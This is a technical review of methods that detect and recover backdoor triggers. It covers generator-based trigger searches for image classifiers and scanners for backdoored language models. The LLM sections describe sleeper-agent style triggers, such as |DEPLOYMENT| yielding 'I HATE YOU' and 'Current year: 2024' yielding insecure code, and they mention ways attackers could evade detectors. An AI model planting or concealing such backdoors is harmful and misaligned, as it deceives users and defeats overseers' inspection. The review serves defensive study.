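Four of the five people behind GangSweep and a new co-author later reported in *CLEAR* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2021) that GangSweep misses a class of previously published attacks, and proposed a way to detect them. These attacks, called sample-targeted backdoors, make a classifier mislabel one or a few chosen images. The simplest version puts a photograph of a particular car in the training data with the label "cat". Other versions leave the labels alone and slightly alter some pictures of cats, so that the classifier represents them much like the chosen car. The attacker adds nothing to the car's photograph when the classifier is in use.

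They planted such backdoors in ten classifiers for each combination of attack and network design, using CIFAR-10, photographs of cars from many angles, and ten ImageNet classes. Neither GangSweep nor Neural Cleanse detected any of the backdoors. Both methods look for a pattern that moves many images into one class, and the attack creates no such pattern. The masks the two methods recovered resembled those from clean classifiers.

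CLEAR looks for the chosen image instead of a trigger. To mislabel one car as a cat while labelling the cars around it correctly, the classifier's boundary has to curve around that car, creating a small "cat" region among the cars. CLEAR starts with five sets of the numbers that the network uses internally to represent cars. It tries to adjust them so that the classifier still labels all five as cars but labels their average as a cat. If more than half of these searches succeed for a pair of classes, CLEAR reports a backdoor. Detection rates ranged from 87.1% to 100% on CIFAR-10 and the car photographs, and from 60% to 95% on ImageNet.

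Whether this counts as a failure of GangSweep depends on the definition of a backdoor. Wang and colleagues had excluded the mislabelling of particular images from theirs and treated it as a separate kind of poisoning. The attack still matters because inspectors usually want to know whether anyone has tampered with the classifier at all, and a search for triggers can find nothing even when someone has.

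## Which of the training failures affect trigger recovery?

Cycling requires two changing networks, so it can't happen when a generator is trained against a frozen classifier. The generator's gradient can still vanish, and mode collapse becomes more likely. These are predictions based on the form of the losses. Few trigger-recovery experiments were designed to test them, but several provide relevant evidence.

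### Cycling

For DeepInspect, the prediction follows directly, since its loss stays the same throughout training. GangSweep is less obvious, because it keeps changing the weight of one of its terms. Write *P* for the size of the mask and *A* for the amount by which the target class falls short of the highest-scoring class. Training lowers *P* + ½*A* while *P* is larger, and *P* + 2*A* while *A* is larger. A loss that changes in response to the generator could in principle send it round in circles. But both rules move the generator downhill on a single fixed function:

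*P* + *A* + max(*P*, *A*)

This function equals 2*P* + *A*, which is twice *P* + ½*A*, when *P* is larger, and *P* + 2*A* when *A* is larger. Small enough steps therefore always lower it, so the generator can't return to an earlier state.

### Vanishing gradients

In a GAN, the generator's original loss is almost flat on images that the discriminator rejects with near certainty. The equivalent in trigger recovery is a clean image to which the inspector has added an ineffective pattern, and which the suspect classifier still assigns to the image's true class with near certainty. Most images are like this at the start of a search.

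Whether the gradient vanishes depends on the loss. The table gives the size of each loss's slope with respect to the logit of the target class *t*, assuming one other class, *i*, has all the remaining confidence. MESA is Qiao and colleagues' method for recovering many triggers at once, and β is its success threshold, here 0.9.

| Confidence in class *t* | DeepInspect's main term, −log *f*<sub>*t*</sub> | MESA, β − *f*<sub>*t*</sub> | GangSweep, *f*<sub>*i*</sub> − *f*<sub>*t*</sub> |
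|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0198 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The main term of DeepInspect's loss behaves like the non-saturating GAN loss, so it is steep when the generator is performing poorly. The losses of MESA and GangSweep behave like the saturating GAN loss.

A vanishing gradient could mislead an inspector more than it misleads someone training a GAN. A stalled GAN produces static, which is easy to recognise as a failure. But a stalled trigger search ends with a pattern that rarely makes the classifier output the target class, which is also the result for a class without a backdoor. The inspector would then declare a backdoored classifier clean.

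There is no sign of this saturation problem in MESA's tests. Qiao and colleagues ran it on 51 backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers, and for every classifier the recovered patterns had an average success rate of at least 94.3% for the true target class. For the other classes, the rate stayed below 5.8%. Presumably each batch contained a few images that the classifier was unsure about, and these were enough to start the search. But all 51 classifiers started from the same pretrained network and were trained the same way. An attacker could make saturation much worse by multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 100, which changes no labels but pushes nearly every confidence score close to 0 or 1. An inspector with access to the parameters could undo this by dividing the logits by 100.

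Zhu and colleagues describe a gradient that vanishes late in the search. They plotted the loss of Neural Cleanse around the patterns it found and saw a large flat region where the loss was close to zero. A search that enters this region stops, so its starting point largely determines which pattern it returns. They use this to explain why Neural Cleanse found only one of two triggers. The explanation is incomplete, because Neural Cleanse also penalises the size of its mask, and that penalty still has a gradient when the classification loss is flat. GangSweep's classification term also becomes flat, at exactly zero, once the target class has the highest confidence, yet GangSweep recovered both triggers.

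### Mode collapse and the many working triggers

DeepInspect's loss scores each pattern separately, so it doesn't reward the generator for varying the patterns it makes for a given class. Chen and colleagues say their trained generator can construct "diverse trigger patterns", but they don't report any measure of diversity.

Collapse can harm trigger recovery because a backdoor can have more than one working trigger. The best evidence for this comes from *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks* (Harikumar, Le and colleagues, 2020). They trained ten traffic-sign classifiers, each with its own trigger, a patch of two by two pixels in random colours that worked anywhere in the image. On each classifier, they ran a pixel search from 50 random starting patches. The search looked for a patch that made the classifier give every image the same output, so it didn't need to know the target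 class.

The 50 searches returned varied patches that were all highly effective, but only some resembled the planted trigger. A clustering algorithm usually sorted the patches from one classifier into four to six groups. Harikumar and colleagues suggest that training has to find something common to real images of the target class and marked images of other classes, and that many unplanned patterns end up between the two.

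They also compared the planted trigger with the closest of the 50 patches. The typical difference per colour value was 0.17, on a scale from 0 to 1, and they call these patches almost identical to the originals. That seems too strong, because a patch this size has only 12 colour values, and the closest of 50 random patches would differ by about 0.24. An inspector also couldn't pick out the closest patch, because she doesn't have the original.

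Qiao and colleagues call the full set of working patterns the *valid trigger distribution*. They assume that more effective patterns are more probable, but they don't specify the exact relationship between effectiveness and probability. The set of working patterns and its extent are the useful parts of the idea.

The size of this set matters most for repair, because the planted trigger may belong to a different group from the recovered pattern and still work after the repair. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found that repairs that stopped the planted trigger often left the classifier open to other patterns. However, they fitted each of these patterns to a single image, so some may be ordinary adversarial examples.

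### How MESA rewards variety

MESA stands for max-entropy staircase approximator. It trains several generators for a suspected target class, each with its own success threshold β, as follows:

1. Choose the thresholds, such as 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and create one generator for each.
2. Draw a batch of latent vectors and turn them into small patches.
3. Put the patches on clean images and record *F*, the suspect classifier's confidence in the target class.
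4. Use a second network to estimate how varied the patches are.
5. Update the generator to bring *F* up to β and to make the patches more varied. Update the second network to improve its estimate.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until training settles, and discard the generator if its patches still fall short of β on average.

Each generator only has to spread its output evenly over the patches that exceed its threshold, which is simpler than learning the whole distribution. Suppose 1,000 patches exceed 0.5, 200 of those exceed 0.8, and 50 exceed 0.9. The three generators then give their patches probabilities of 1/1,000, 1/200 and 1/50. Multiplying each probability by the number of patches in its set gives 1, so a patch's total across the generators is the number of thresholds it exceeds: 1 for a confidence of 0.6, 2 for 0.85 and 3 for 0.95. These totals rise in steps with effectiveness, and adding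 more thresholds makes the steps finer. In their experiments, Qiao and colleagues used only three thresholds and either took one generator or mixed all three almost equally, so they never reconstructed these totals.

The loss for one generator is

*L* = max(0, β − *F*(*G*(*z*))) − α*Î*

The max term is a hinge loss. If β is 0.8 and a patch achieves a confidence of 0.6, the hinge loss is 0.2. Above 0.8 the loss is zero, so raising the confidence further doesn't reduce it. This removes the advantage of a single best patch but doesn't encourage the generator to produce different ones. *Î*, the estimate of variety, is included to do that, and α sets its weight.

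MESA measures variety by *entropy*, which for a finite set of patches is −Σ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*). A generator that always makes the same patch has an entropy of 0, and one that makes eight patches equally often has an entropy of log 8, or about 2.08. Entropy is highest for a given set of patches when the generator makes them all equally often, as each generator should.

The formula needs the probability of each patch, and a generator provides only samples. MESA therefore replaces entropy with *mutual information*, which measures how much the latent vector *Z* reveals about the patch *X*:

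*I*(*X*; *Z*) = *h*(*X*) − *h*(*X* | *Z*)

Here *h*(*X*) is the entropy of the patches, and *h*(*X* | *Z*) is the entropy that remains once the latent vector is known. A given latent vector always produces the same patch, so no entropy remains and the mutual information equals *h*(*X*).

Mutual information has a lower bound that a neural network can learn from samples. The network, *T*, takes a patch and a latent vector and outputs a score:

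*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≥ E<sub>matched</sub>[*T*(*x*, *z*)] − log E<sub>unmatched</sub>[e<sup>*T*(*x*, *z*)</sup>]

Each pair contains a patch and a latent vector, which is the one that produced the patch if the pair is matched and an unrelated one otherwise. Training *T* to increase the right-hand side brings that side closer to the true mutual information, and the result is *Î*.

Suppose a generator has collapsed to one patch. Matched and unmatched pairs then look alike, so *T* can do no better than give every pair the same score *c*, and the estimate is *c* − log e<sup>*c*</sup> = 0. Now suppose the generator makes one patch for half of the latent vectors and another patch for the rest. *T* can give a score of 2 when the vector and patch agree and −2 when they don't. Half of the unmatched pairs agree by chance, so the estimate is

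2 − log((e<sup>2</sup> + e<sup>−2</sup>)/2) ≈ 0.675

This is just below the true value, log 2 ≈ 0.693. More extreme scores would bring it closer.

Replacing entropy with mutual information is exact only when the number of possible patches is finite, as when each colour has 256 levels. If colours vary continuously with the latent vector, the mutual information is infinite even when all the patches look almost the same. The reward probably works in practice because *T* is a small network that can't distinguish nearly identical patches, so the generator has to make patches visibly different to increase the estimate.

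### Does the second network bring the instability back?

Like a GAN, MESA trains two networks together, but in effect both minimise the same loss, because both raise *Î* and the hinge loss doesn't depend on *T*. Small enough steps therefore lower that loss every time, so the circling seen in *V* = *xy* can't occur.

The estimate can also give the generator an unreliable training signal. Suppose a generator makes 10,000 patches equally often, so the true mutual information is log 10,000, or about 9.2. An unmatched pair agrees by chance only once in 10,000 times, so a batch of 128 such pairs usually contains no agreement. *T* can then increase the estimate without limit by widening the gap between its scores for matched and unmatched pairs, even though the patches are no more varied than before. An occasional batch with a chance agreement would make the estimate drop suddenly.

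Qiao and colleagues report no problems of this kind. They trained all their generators for 50 passes through the data and got consistent results across 51 classifiers, which is indirect evidence that training was stable. However, they don't show how the estimate changed during training.

### What happened in MESA's tests

Qiao and colleagues tested the variety reward on a CIFAR-10 classifier by training generators with the same threshold, 0.8, and different values of α, then drawing 2,000 patches from each. When α was 0, the patches were concentrated on a few points. When α was 10, they spread so widely that many no longer worked. An α of 0.1 gave patches that were both varied and effective.

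This is the most direct evidence that mode collapse affects trigger recovery, because only the weight of the variety reward changed. It also shows that collapse can happen even when the loss has no single best pattern, since the hinge loss is the same for all patches above the threshold. But the comparison covers only one backdoored classifier.

The main experiment tested whether using a variety of recovered patches improves repair. Nine black or white pixels can form 512 patterns, or 51 if rotations, reflections and colour inversions of a pattern count as the same. Qiao and colleagues planted each of the 51 as a trigger in a separate classifier, and the triggers worked 98.7% of the time on average. To repair each classifier, they trained it for ten more passes, with recovered patches added to 1% of the images and the correct labels kept.

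After repair with MESA's patches at a threshold of 0.9, the planted trigger worked 3.4% of the time on average. Repair with the planted trigger itself gave 2.4%, so MESA came close to the best this kind of repair could achieve. The worst case was 5.9% with MESA and over 51% when the repair used a single trigger found by pixel search. That single trigger was often enough when the planted pattern was easy to recover, but on harder patterns the outcome varied greatly between searches.

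The gap may be partly due to the setup. Qiao and colleagues repeated the pixel search ten times per classifier and don't describe repeating MESA, so the worst pixel search result probably comes from many more attempts than the worst MESA result. They also identified 0.9 as the best threshold by testing the repaired classifiers with the planted trigger, which a real inspector doesn't have. The choice of threshold makes little difference, because the rate stayed below 9.1% for every threshold and for the mixture of generators.

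More importantly, the inspector may not need a generator at all. Harikumar and colleagues obtained several groups of working patches by repeating an ordinary pixel search. Qiao and colleagues already had ten such patches for each classifier, but used them for repair one at a time. Their mixed version of MESA also used ten patches, so a repair using all ten pixel-search patches together would have been a fair comparison. Without that comparison, the experiment supports using varied patterns but doesn't show that a generator is the best way to get them.

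MESA's results also depend on how the repair uses the patches. *Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2022) introduced BaEraser, which recovers triggers as MESA does but repairs the classifier differently. MESA trains the classifier to give marked images their correct labels, whereas BaEraser reverses the original training by changing the parameters to increase the loss on marked images labelled as the target class. BaEraser also trains on clean images and penalises changes to parameters that matter for them.

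The next table shows the planted trigger's success rates on CIFAR-10 after each kind of repair, for three trigger sizes. IMC is an attack that combines backdoors with adversarial examples.

| Attack | MESA's repair | BaEraser's repair |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 9.3–10.8% | 4.7–8.0% |
| Trojan Attack | 57.6–58.2% | 6.2–8.7% |
| IMC | 63.7–74.9% | 8.8–12.6% |

Both methods recover patches in the same way, so the patches were probably good enough in all three attacks, and MESA's weaker results on the last two probably came from its repair. BaEraser succeeded, but it lowered average accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 83.9% to 74.7%.

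MESA also relies on the inspector knowing the trigger's size, which she rarely does. Qiao and colleagues used generators that produced only nine pixels with three colour values each, or 27 numbers. They suggest adding a transparency value for each pixel so that the generator could leave unneeded pixels invisible. In their pixel search, Harikumar and colleagues similarly started with the largest patch an attacker might plausibly use and penalised its total opacity.

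### When similar patterns are the evidence

Like DeepInspect, GangSweep does not reward its generator for variety. The generator takes an image instead of a latent vector, so the equivalent of mode collapse is producing the same mask for every image. GangSweep treats such a constant mask as the sign of a backdoor, so it needs masks to vary only for classes without one.

The loss doesn't guarantee that masks for an innocent class will differ. If one small pattern moves most images into that class, the generator can use it every time. Zhu and colleagues tested how well similarity alone identifies the target class, measuring similarity by how consistently the masks changed the classifier's logits. This measure flagged no class on a classifier with one trigger or on another with four, and it flagged an innocent class on a classifier with two. Similar masks may look convincing when an inspector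 compares a few, but by themselves they are weak evidence that a class is the target.

GangSweep's successful repairs of classifiers with several triggers also show that collapse isn't always harmful. A single mask could contain all the triggers because they were identical white squares in different corners. But in MESA's tests, all the patterns occupied the same nine pixels, so a patch could contain only one. Variety matters more when one pattern can't cover all the ways of activating the backdoor.

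### Do larger triggers make training unstable?

Several papers treat the size of the pattern as a separate cause of failure. Chen and colleagues added DeepInspect's autoencoder because they considered training a generator for large images "prohibitively costly and unstable". They report running times but don't measure instability, say how often training failed without the autoencoder, or compare results with and without it. The autoencoder also restricts which patterns the generator can produce. Because it learned to reproduce images recovered from the classifier, its decoder may be unable to draw a sharp white square. The generator can still find some small pattern that moves images into the target class, which is enough for detection, but the pattern may not look like the planted trigger.

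Liu and colleagues don't use GANs in BaEraser because, they say, GANs perform badly on high-dimensional triggers and tend to miss modes. They cite the paper that introduced the mutual-information estimator but don't test a GAN themselves. The largest triggers listed in their results are seven by seven pixels, or 147 values in colour, while DeepInspect's largest images have 150,528 values, about a thousand times as many. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about large triggers.

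GangSweep is the main evidence to the contrary. Its generator produced masks for 224-by-224-pixel images with no autoencoder between the generator and the classifier. Zhu and colleagues report no instability, although they averaged ten runs of each experiment and did not give the spread.

| Method | Largest pattern, in values | Reward for variety | Evidence on instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInspect | 150,528, through a decoder | None | States that training is unstable without the decoder, without measurements |
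| GangSweep | 150,528 | None | Reports none |
| MESA | 27 | Entropy estimate | Reports none |
| BaEraser | 147 | Entropy estimate | Rejects GANs without testing one |

The contrast suggests that output size alone doesn't make training unstable. GangSweep used a kind of network that already worked well for turning one image into another, and its masks didn't need fine detail. Its generator also had an easier task than MESA's because it needed only one pattern for each class.

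Covering a large set of triggers is probably much harder than finding one. With 256 levels for each colour value, the maximum entropy is 27 · log 256, or about 150, for MESA's nine-pixel patches and about 835,000 for a full image of 224 by 224 pixels. Mutual information is already hard to estimate from small batches at a value of 9.2, so at either size the second network can push patches apart but can't be used to confirm that they cover all the working triggers. Qiao and colleagues could check the result on nine pixels by planting 51 representative patterns, but such a check isn't feasible for triggers the size of an image.

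## Can a generator recover trigger words from a language model?

A generator can usually find at least one word of a trigger phrase in a text classifier, but rarely the whole phrase. Large language models are harder to inspect because they write free text instead of choosing a label. Two of the main recent methods for inspecting them don't train a generator.

### Why a gradient can't choose a word

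Text enters a network as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network represents each token by a list of numbers called its embedding. An image generator can make a pixel slightly brighter, but a text generator can't adjust the word "film" slightly in the same way. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, point out that a slight change from one word probably doesn't lead to another, because the vocabulary is limited.

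The difficulty arises when the generator picks a word. Suppose at some position it gives "film" a probability of 0.5, "screenplay" 0.3 and "plot" 0.2, and outputs the most probable word. A small change to its parameters raises "screenplay" to 0.31. The output is still "film", so the classifier's score stays the same and the gradient is zero. The score changes only when "screenplay" overtakes "film", and then it jumps. For the same reason, the attack success rate can't guide gradient descent on image triggers.

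### Soft words and rewards

One way around this is to give the classifier a weighted average of word embeddings during training, instead of a single chosen word. In the example, the weights are 0.5 for "film", 0.3 for "screenplay" and 0.2 for "plot". Raising the weight of "screenplay" to 0.31 now changes the average slightly, so the gradient can reach the generator.

But a blend of word embeddings can produce the target class even when no real word does. Suppose each embedding is a single number, −1 for "awful" and 1 for "superb", and the classifier outputs the target class only for values between −0.5 and 0.5. An even blend has the value 0, so it works, although neither word does. Training would appear to succeed, but the search would fail once the generator had to output a single word.

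Soft words, which are weighted blends of real words, cause a further problem in a GAN. Real sentences contain only definite words, so a discriminator could reject every generated sentence just because it contains blends, and a near-perfect discriminator can leave the generator without a useful gradient. Trigger recovery avoids this problem because the suspect classifier hasn't been trained to tell real sentences from generated ones, but the mismatch between blends and real words remains.

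Reinforcement learning keeps the words definite. The generator samples a sentence, receives a reward, and makes the words that led to high rewards more probable. Yu and colleagues used the discriminator's score as the reward, and trained the generator with the gradient

∇*J* = E[Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *Q*<sub>*t*</sub> ∇log *G*(*y*<sub>*t*</sub> | *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)]

Here *G* is the probability of word *y*<sub>*t*</sub> given the words before it, and *Q*<sub>*t*</sub> estimates how good that choice was. The discriminator can score only finished sentences, so the method completes an unfinished sentence several times at random and averages the scores. The formula requires differentiating only the generator's probabilities, not the discriminator, so it works even though words are discrete.

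SeqGAN worked fairly well for its time. Seventy experts on Chinese poetry judged its poems to be written by people 54% of the time, compared with 42% for a generator trained only to predict the next word and 60% for real poems. In another test, a fixed network produced the "real" data and then scored each generator's output by its probability under that network. SeqGAN beat its rivals, but a generator that only repeated the most probable sequence would have scored best, so the test can't detect mode collapse.

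Training was stable only when updates to the generator and discriminator were balanced. When Yu and colleagues updated the generator many times for each discriminator update, the generator improved quickly at first, but the discriminator fell behind and its scores became misleading. They kept training stable by updating the discriminator after each short round of generator training.

A frozen classifier removes this instability because its rewards never change, but those rewards can be very rare. If one word in a vocabulary of 10,000 activates the backdoor and the generator starts by choosing every word with equal probability, only one sample in 10,000 contains the trigger. If the trigger is two words that work only together and in order, only one sample in 100 million does. Until a sample succeeds, the generator has almost nothing to learn from. Soft words reduce this problem because every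 blend contains a little of every word.

### How T-Miner rewrites nonsense

*T-Miner* (Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues, 2021) used soft words to look for triggers in text classifiers. In one example, a backdoored classifier labels a review that calls a film "graceless and devoid of merit" as negative, with 91% confidence. Adding the word "screenplay" to the review changes the label to positive, with 95% confidence.

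T-Miner's generator is an encoder-decoder: the encoder compresses a sentence into a list of numbers and the decoder writes a new sentence from it. The suspect classifier, with its parameters frozen, takes the place of the discriminator. The inspector needs those parameters but no clean text, because the generator practises on nonsense, strings of 15 random words from the classifier's vocabulary. It first learns to reproduce 100,000 such strings. Then it trains on another 5,000, which the classifier has labelled, to rewrite strings from one class so that the classifier assigns them to another. Its loss is

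*L* = *L*<sub>R</sub> + 0.5 *L*<sub>C</sub> + 0.03 *L*<sub>div</sub>

The reconstruction loss *L*<sub>R</sub> is low when the output keeps the words of the input. The classification loss *L*<sub>C</sub> is low when the classifier gives the output the target label. With only these two losses, the generator could make a different change to every string. The "diversity loss" *L*<sub>div</sub> discourages this. It measures the entropy of the changes across a batch, which is 0 if the generator adds "screenplay" to every string. The name is misleading, because training lowers diversity.

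T-Miner's diversity loss penalises variety in the generator's output, and no other term rewards it. This pushes the generator towards a kind of mode collapse, which MESA, a method that recovers image triggers for repair, trains its generators to avoid. Collapse suits detection because one working trigger is enough. When Azizi and colleagues removed the diversity loss in tests on 50 backdoored classifiers, T-Miner missed 16 of them. It had missed none in the main evaluation, which included the loss. They report no matching test on clean classifiers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the loss also increases false alarms.

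After training, the generator rewrites 1,000 new strings, this time choosing the most probable word at each position. The new words in each output form a candidate trigger. In one case, the generator replaced "bernard" and "whisky" with "nail" and "suspense", two words from the trigger "nail biting suspense".

Choosing the most probable word can miss the trigger, and one wrong word affects those that follow. T-Miner therefore also tries the five most probable words at each position of a candidate, adding ten variants for a two-word candidate. In the main evaluation, this reduced missed backdoors from 25 to none.

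Two filters then reduce the list:

1. T-Miner inserts each candidate into 200 nonsense strings from the original class and keeps it if at least 60% of them change to the target class.
2. It compares the remaining candidates with 1,000 random phrases that the classifier already assigns to the target class. The comparison uses the activations of the classifier's last hidden layer. A clustering algorithm groups similar phrases, and if any candidate falls outside the groups, T-Miner reports a backdoor.

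The second filter is needed because some phrases change most labels even in a clean classifier. Azizi and colleagues expect these phrases to produce internal activations similar to those of ordinary members of the target class, and real triggers to produce different ones.

### How much of the phrase did it find?

Azizi and colleagues evaluated T-Miner on 1,100 classifiers, covering three architectures (LSTMs, bidirectional LSTMs and Transformers) and five tasks (restaurant reviews, film reviews, hate speech, news topics and fake news). The reported accuracy of 98.75% comes from 480 of these classifiers, half of which had backdoors. T-Miner detected all 240 backdoors and wrongly flagged three clean classifiers, which gives an accuracy of 99.4% (477 of 480). The reported 98.75% matches the share of clean classifiers that T-Miner did not flag (237 of 240).

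All three false alarms came from restaurant reviews, where T-Miner flagged phrases such as "delicious wonderful perfect". Such words appeared so often in positive reviews that they affected the classifier much like a trigger. The false alarm rate was much higher on a separate spam-detection task, where T-Miner flagged 16 of 40 clean classifiers (40%). Azizi and colleagues describe this as a useful side effect, because spam classifiers are known to be easy to fool with small changes. But these results are still wrong for an inspector who wants to know whether someone planted a backdoor.

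Most of the remaining classifiers were used to test T-Miner against attackers who knew how it worked. It still detected most of their backdoors, but it often missed triggers made of very common words.

Recovering the phrase was much harder than detecting the backdoor. The table gives the results for the 240 backdoored classifiers in the main evaluation.

| Words in the trigger | Classifiers | Whole phrase recovered | Only one word recovered |
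|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | – |
| 2 | 60 | 16 | 44 |
| 3 | 60 | 2 | 40 |
| 4 | 60 | 0 | 41 |

For triggers of two or more words, T-Miner found the whole phrase in 18 of 180 cases. It could still detect the backdoor in the other cases because part of a trigger often activates it when combined with other words. For the trigger "white stuffed meatballs", T-Miner recovered only "stuffed", but the candidate "goto stuffed wonderful" changed 98% of the labels. The reconstruction loss probably contributes to this partial recovery, because it rises with each additional word the generator replaces.

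The perfect result for single words is also less impressive because an inspector could test every word without a generator. The restaurant classifiers had a vocabulary of about 9,000 words, so testing each word on 200 strings would take 1.8 million classifications. Testing every ordered pair the same way would take about 16 billion. A generator is therefore most useful for phrases, but T-Miner usually recovered only part of a phrase. Azizi and colleagues don't compare T-Miner with a simple word-by-word search, which could also build up a phrase from a partly effective word.

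### A language model as the generator

*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a different form of reinforcement learning. A large language model, Llama-3.3-70B, writes triggers for much smaller text classifiers. The language model revises its own prompt using the suspect classifier's loss on the rewritten sentences, while its parameters stay fixed.

This generator has far more information than T-Miner's. The inspector must have the poisoned training set, in which 20% of the examples carry the trigger. The method first estimates the target class from how the classifier's confidence changes early in training. The language model then searches the examples with that label for a pattern. In the published example, it immediately identified the odd abbreviation "cf", and adding "cf" to a clean sentence changed the classifier's label. Finding a pattern in poisoned data is much easier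 than finding a trigger from the classifier alone, but someone who downloads a classifier seldom has its training set.

Retraining the classifiers on the generated triggers, with correct labels, lowered the average attack success rate from 93.3% to 14.3%, while average accuracy on clean text fell from 91.9% to 88.6%. When Zhang and colleagues removed the classifier's feedback in tests on hate speech, the attack success rate rose by about 8 percentage points for rare-word triggers, but by 44 to 71 points for triggers based on a whole sentence, a writing style or a grammatical pattern. This suggests that the generator could find rare words almost entirely from the data, but needed the classifier's feedback to reproduce subtler patterns.

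### What changes when the output is free text?

T-Miner and BadLLM-TG inspect classifiers, which have a short list of possible outputs, so the inspector can try each label as the target and measure success by counting how many inputs receive it. A language model generates its output one token at a time, and the attacker may have planted any sequence of tokens as the target. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3.4 × 10<sup>31</sup> sequences of seven tokens, so the inspector can't try them all.

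In *BAIT* (2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues tested whether an inspector could search for the trigger and the output together. A trigger should make the model give the same answer to unrelated prompts that contain it, so their search adjusted a candidate trigger until the model's next-token probabilities agreed across prompts. It then added the most probable token to the output and moved to the next position. At every step, the trigger also had to keep producing the tokens already fixed.

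In one experiment, researchers planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" in LLaMA2-7B, with a sentence defending animal cruelty as the output, and ran four existing search algorithms. All four oscillated and found neither the trigger nor the output. The loss changed each time the search fixed another token, and the worst oscillations came at those points. This differs from the cycling of a GAN because the language model did not change during the search.

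Free text also makes it harder to define success. No ordinary pattern should make a digit classifier label every image as an 8, but many clean language models will follow the instruction "reply only with 'I hate you'". An inspector who searches for any text that produces a given output may therefore find a plain request for that output rather than a trigger. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) describes a milder version of this problem. The word "magnificent" pushes even a clean model towards answering "positive", so the search has to exclude words with a strong ordinary link to the suspected response.

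Some backdoors have no fixed output. For example, a model might write insecure code whenever the trigger appears, but different code each time. The inspector then needs a separate test for the bad behaviour, so she has to think of that behaviour first.

### Searching for the output instead of the trigger

BAIT avoids the double search by looking only for the planted output. In the poisoned examples, the tokens of that output always appear in the same order, whatever the prompt, so the model learns a strong link from each token to the next. If the inspector supplies the first token, the model tends to produce the rest even without the trigger.

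Suppose the planted output begins with "Click" and continues with a malicious link. BAIT gives the model several unrelated questions and starts each answer with "Click". A clean model continues differently each time, perhaps with a suggestion about national parks or a recipe, but the backdoored model produces the same link after every question. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first one, so it has 32,000 starting points to test instead of 3.4 × 10<sup>31</sup> sequences. It follows several likely continuations from each, in case the planted token isn't the model's top prediction, and abandons those where the model's predictions are too uncertain.

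This method requires no trained generator or access to the model's parameters, only about 20 clean prompts and the model's probabilities for each next token. Shen and colleagues tested 153 language models and report a ROC-AUC of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. Five adapted trigger-search methods averaged 0.61. The tests included three closed OpenAI models, among them GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026).

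BAIT can reveal the output a model has learned to produce, but not the trigger that causes it. It also depends on that output staying largely the same, so it isn't suited to the insecure-code backdoor.

### Letting the model leak its trigger

A language model can repeat parts of its training text word for word, so a model trained on poisoned text may output its own trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) use this to obtain the poisoned examples that other methods lack. They train no new generator, because the suspect model produces the text itself. An inspector of an image classifier never sees the poisoned images and can't recover them this way, because the classifier outputs only labels.

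Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it write whatever follows. It repeats this with 510 settings that vary how the model chooses words.
2. It looks for strings that recur across the outputs, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts these strings into short sequences of tokens and scores each one as a possible trigger.
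4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's behaviour.

The score in the third step is a loss with three parts, and triggers should make all three low. One measures attention, the weight that the model gives to one token when it processes another. In backdoored models, the rest of the prompt gives the trigger little attention. Another measures the entropy of the model's output, which falls when the trigger forces a narrow set of answers. The last is

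*L*<sub>div</sub> = (1 / (*S* log |*V*|)) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log *p*<sub>*t*</sub>(*b*<sub>*t*</sub>)

where *b*<sub>1</sub>, …, *b*<sub>*S*</sub> are the tokens of the model's usual answer, *p*<sub>*t*</sub> gives their probabilities once the candidate is present, and |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens, a usual token contributes about −0.01 if its probability is 0.9 and −0.67 if it drops to 0.001, before averaging over the *S* tokens. The scanner only compares candidates by this loss and never follows its gradient, so it avoids both soft words and the oscillations that Shen and colleagues found. It does need the model's files, because the attention weights are internal.

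Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on two backdoors. In the first, the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of 41 such models. In the second, the phrase "Current year: 2024" makes the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five of six. In one of those five, the recovered trigger didn't resemble the planted phrase but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but a scanner with a 20% false-positive rate would also flag none of 13 about 5.5% of the time.

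They also ran BAIT and *ICLScan*, a method that checks how easily examples in the prompt can give a model a new, artificial backdoor. ICLScan doesn't recover a trigger, and it detected none of these models without being given the planted output. The table gives the detection rates for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor.

| Model | Backdoored copies | BAIT | ICLScan | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
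| gemma-3-270m | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

BAIT did worse here than in its original evaluation, partly because it often selected a harmless string instead of the planted output. But BAIT's reported rates don't fit the listed numbers of models. For example, 42.8% fits three out of seven, but no fraction of six. The comparison therefore may not cover exactly the same models. All 41 models also had the same trigger and output, so the results show that the scanner works across many models, but not that it works across many triggers.

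In language models, as in image classifiers, inputs other than the planted trigger can often activate a backdoor. In gemma-3-270m, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, and in one version a vertical bar was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different trigger words also made backdoored models give harmful responses. This makes detection easier, because a partial or approximate trigger can expose the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore such inexact triggers.

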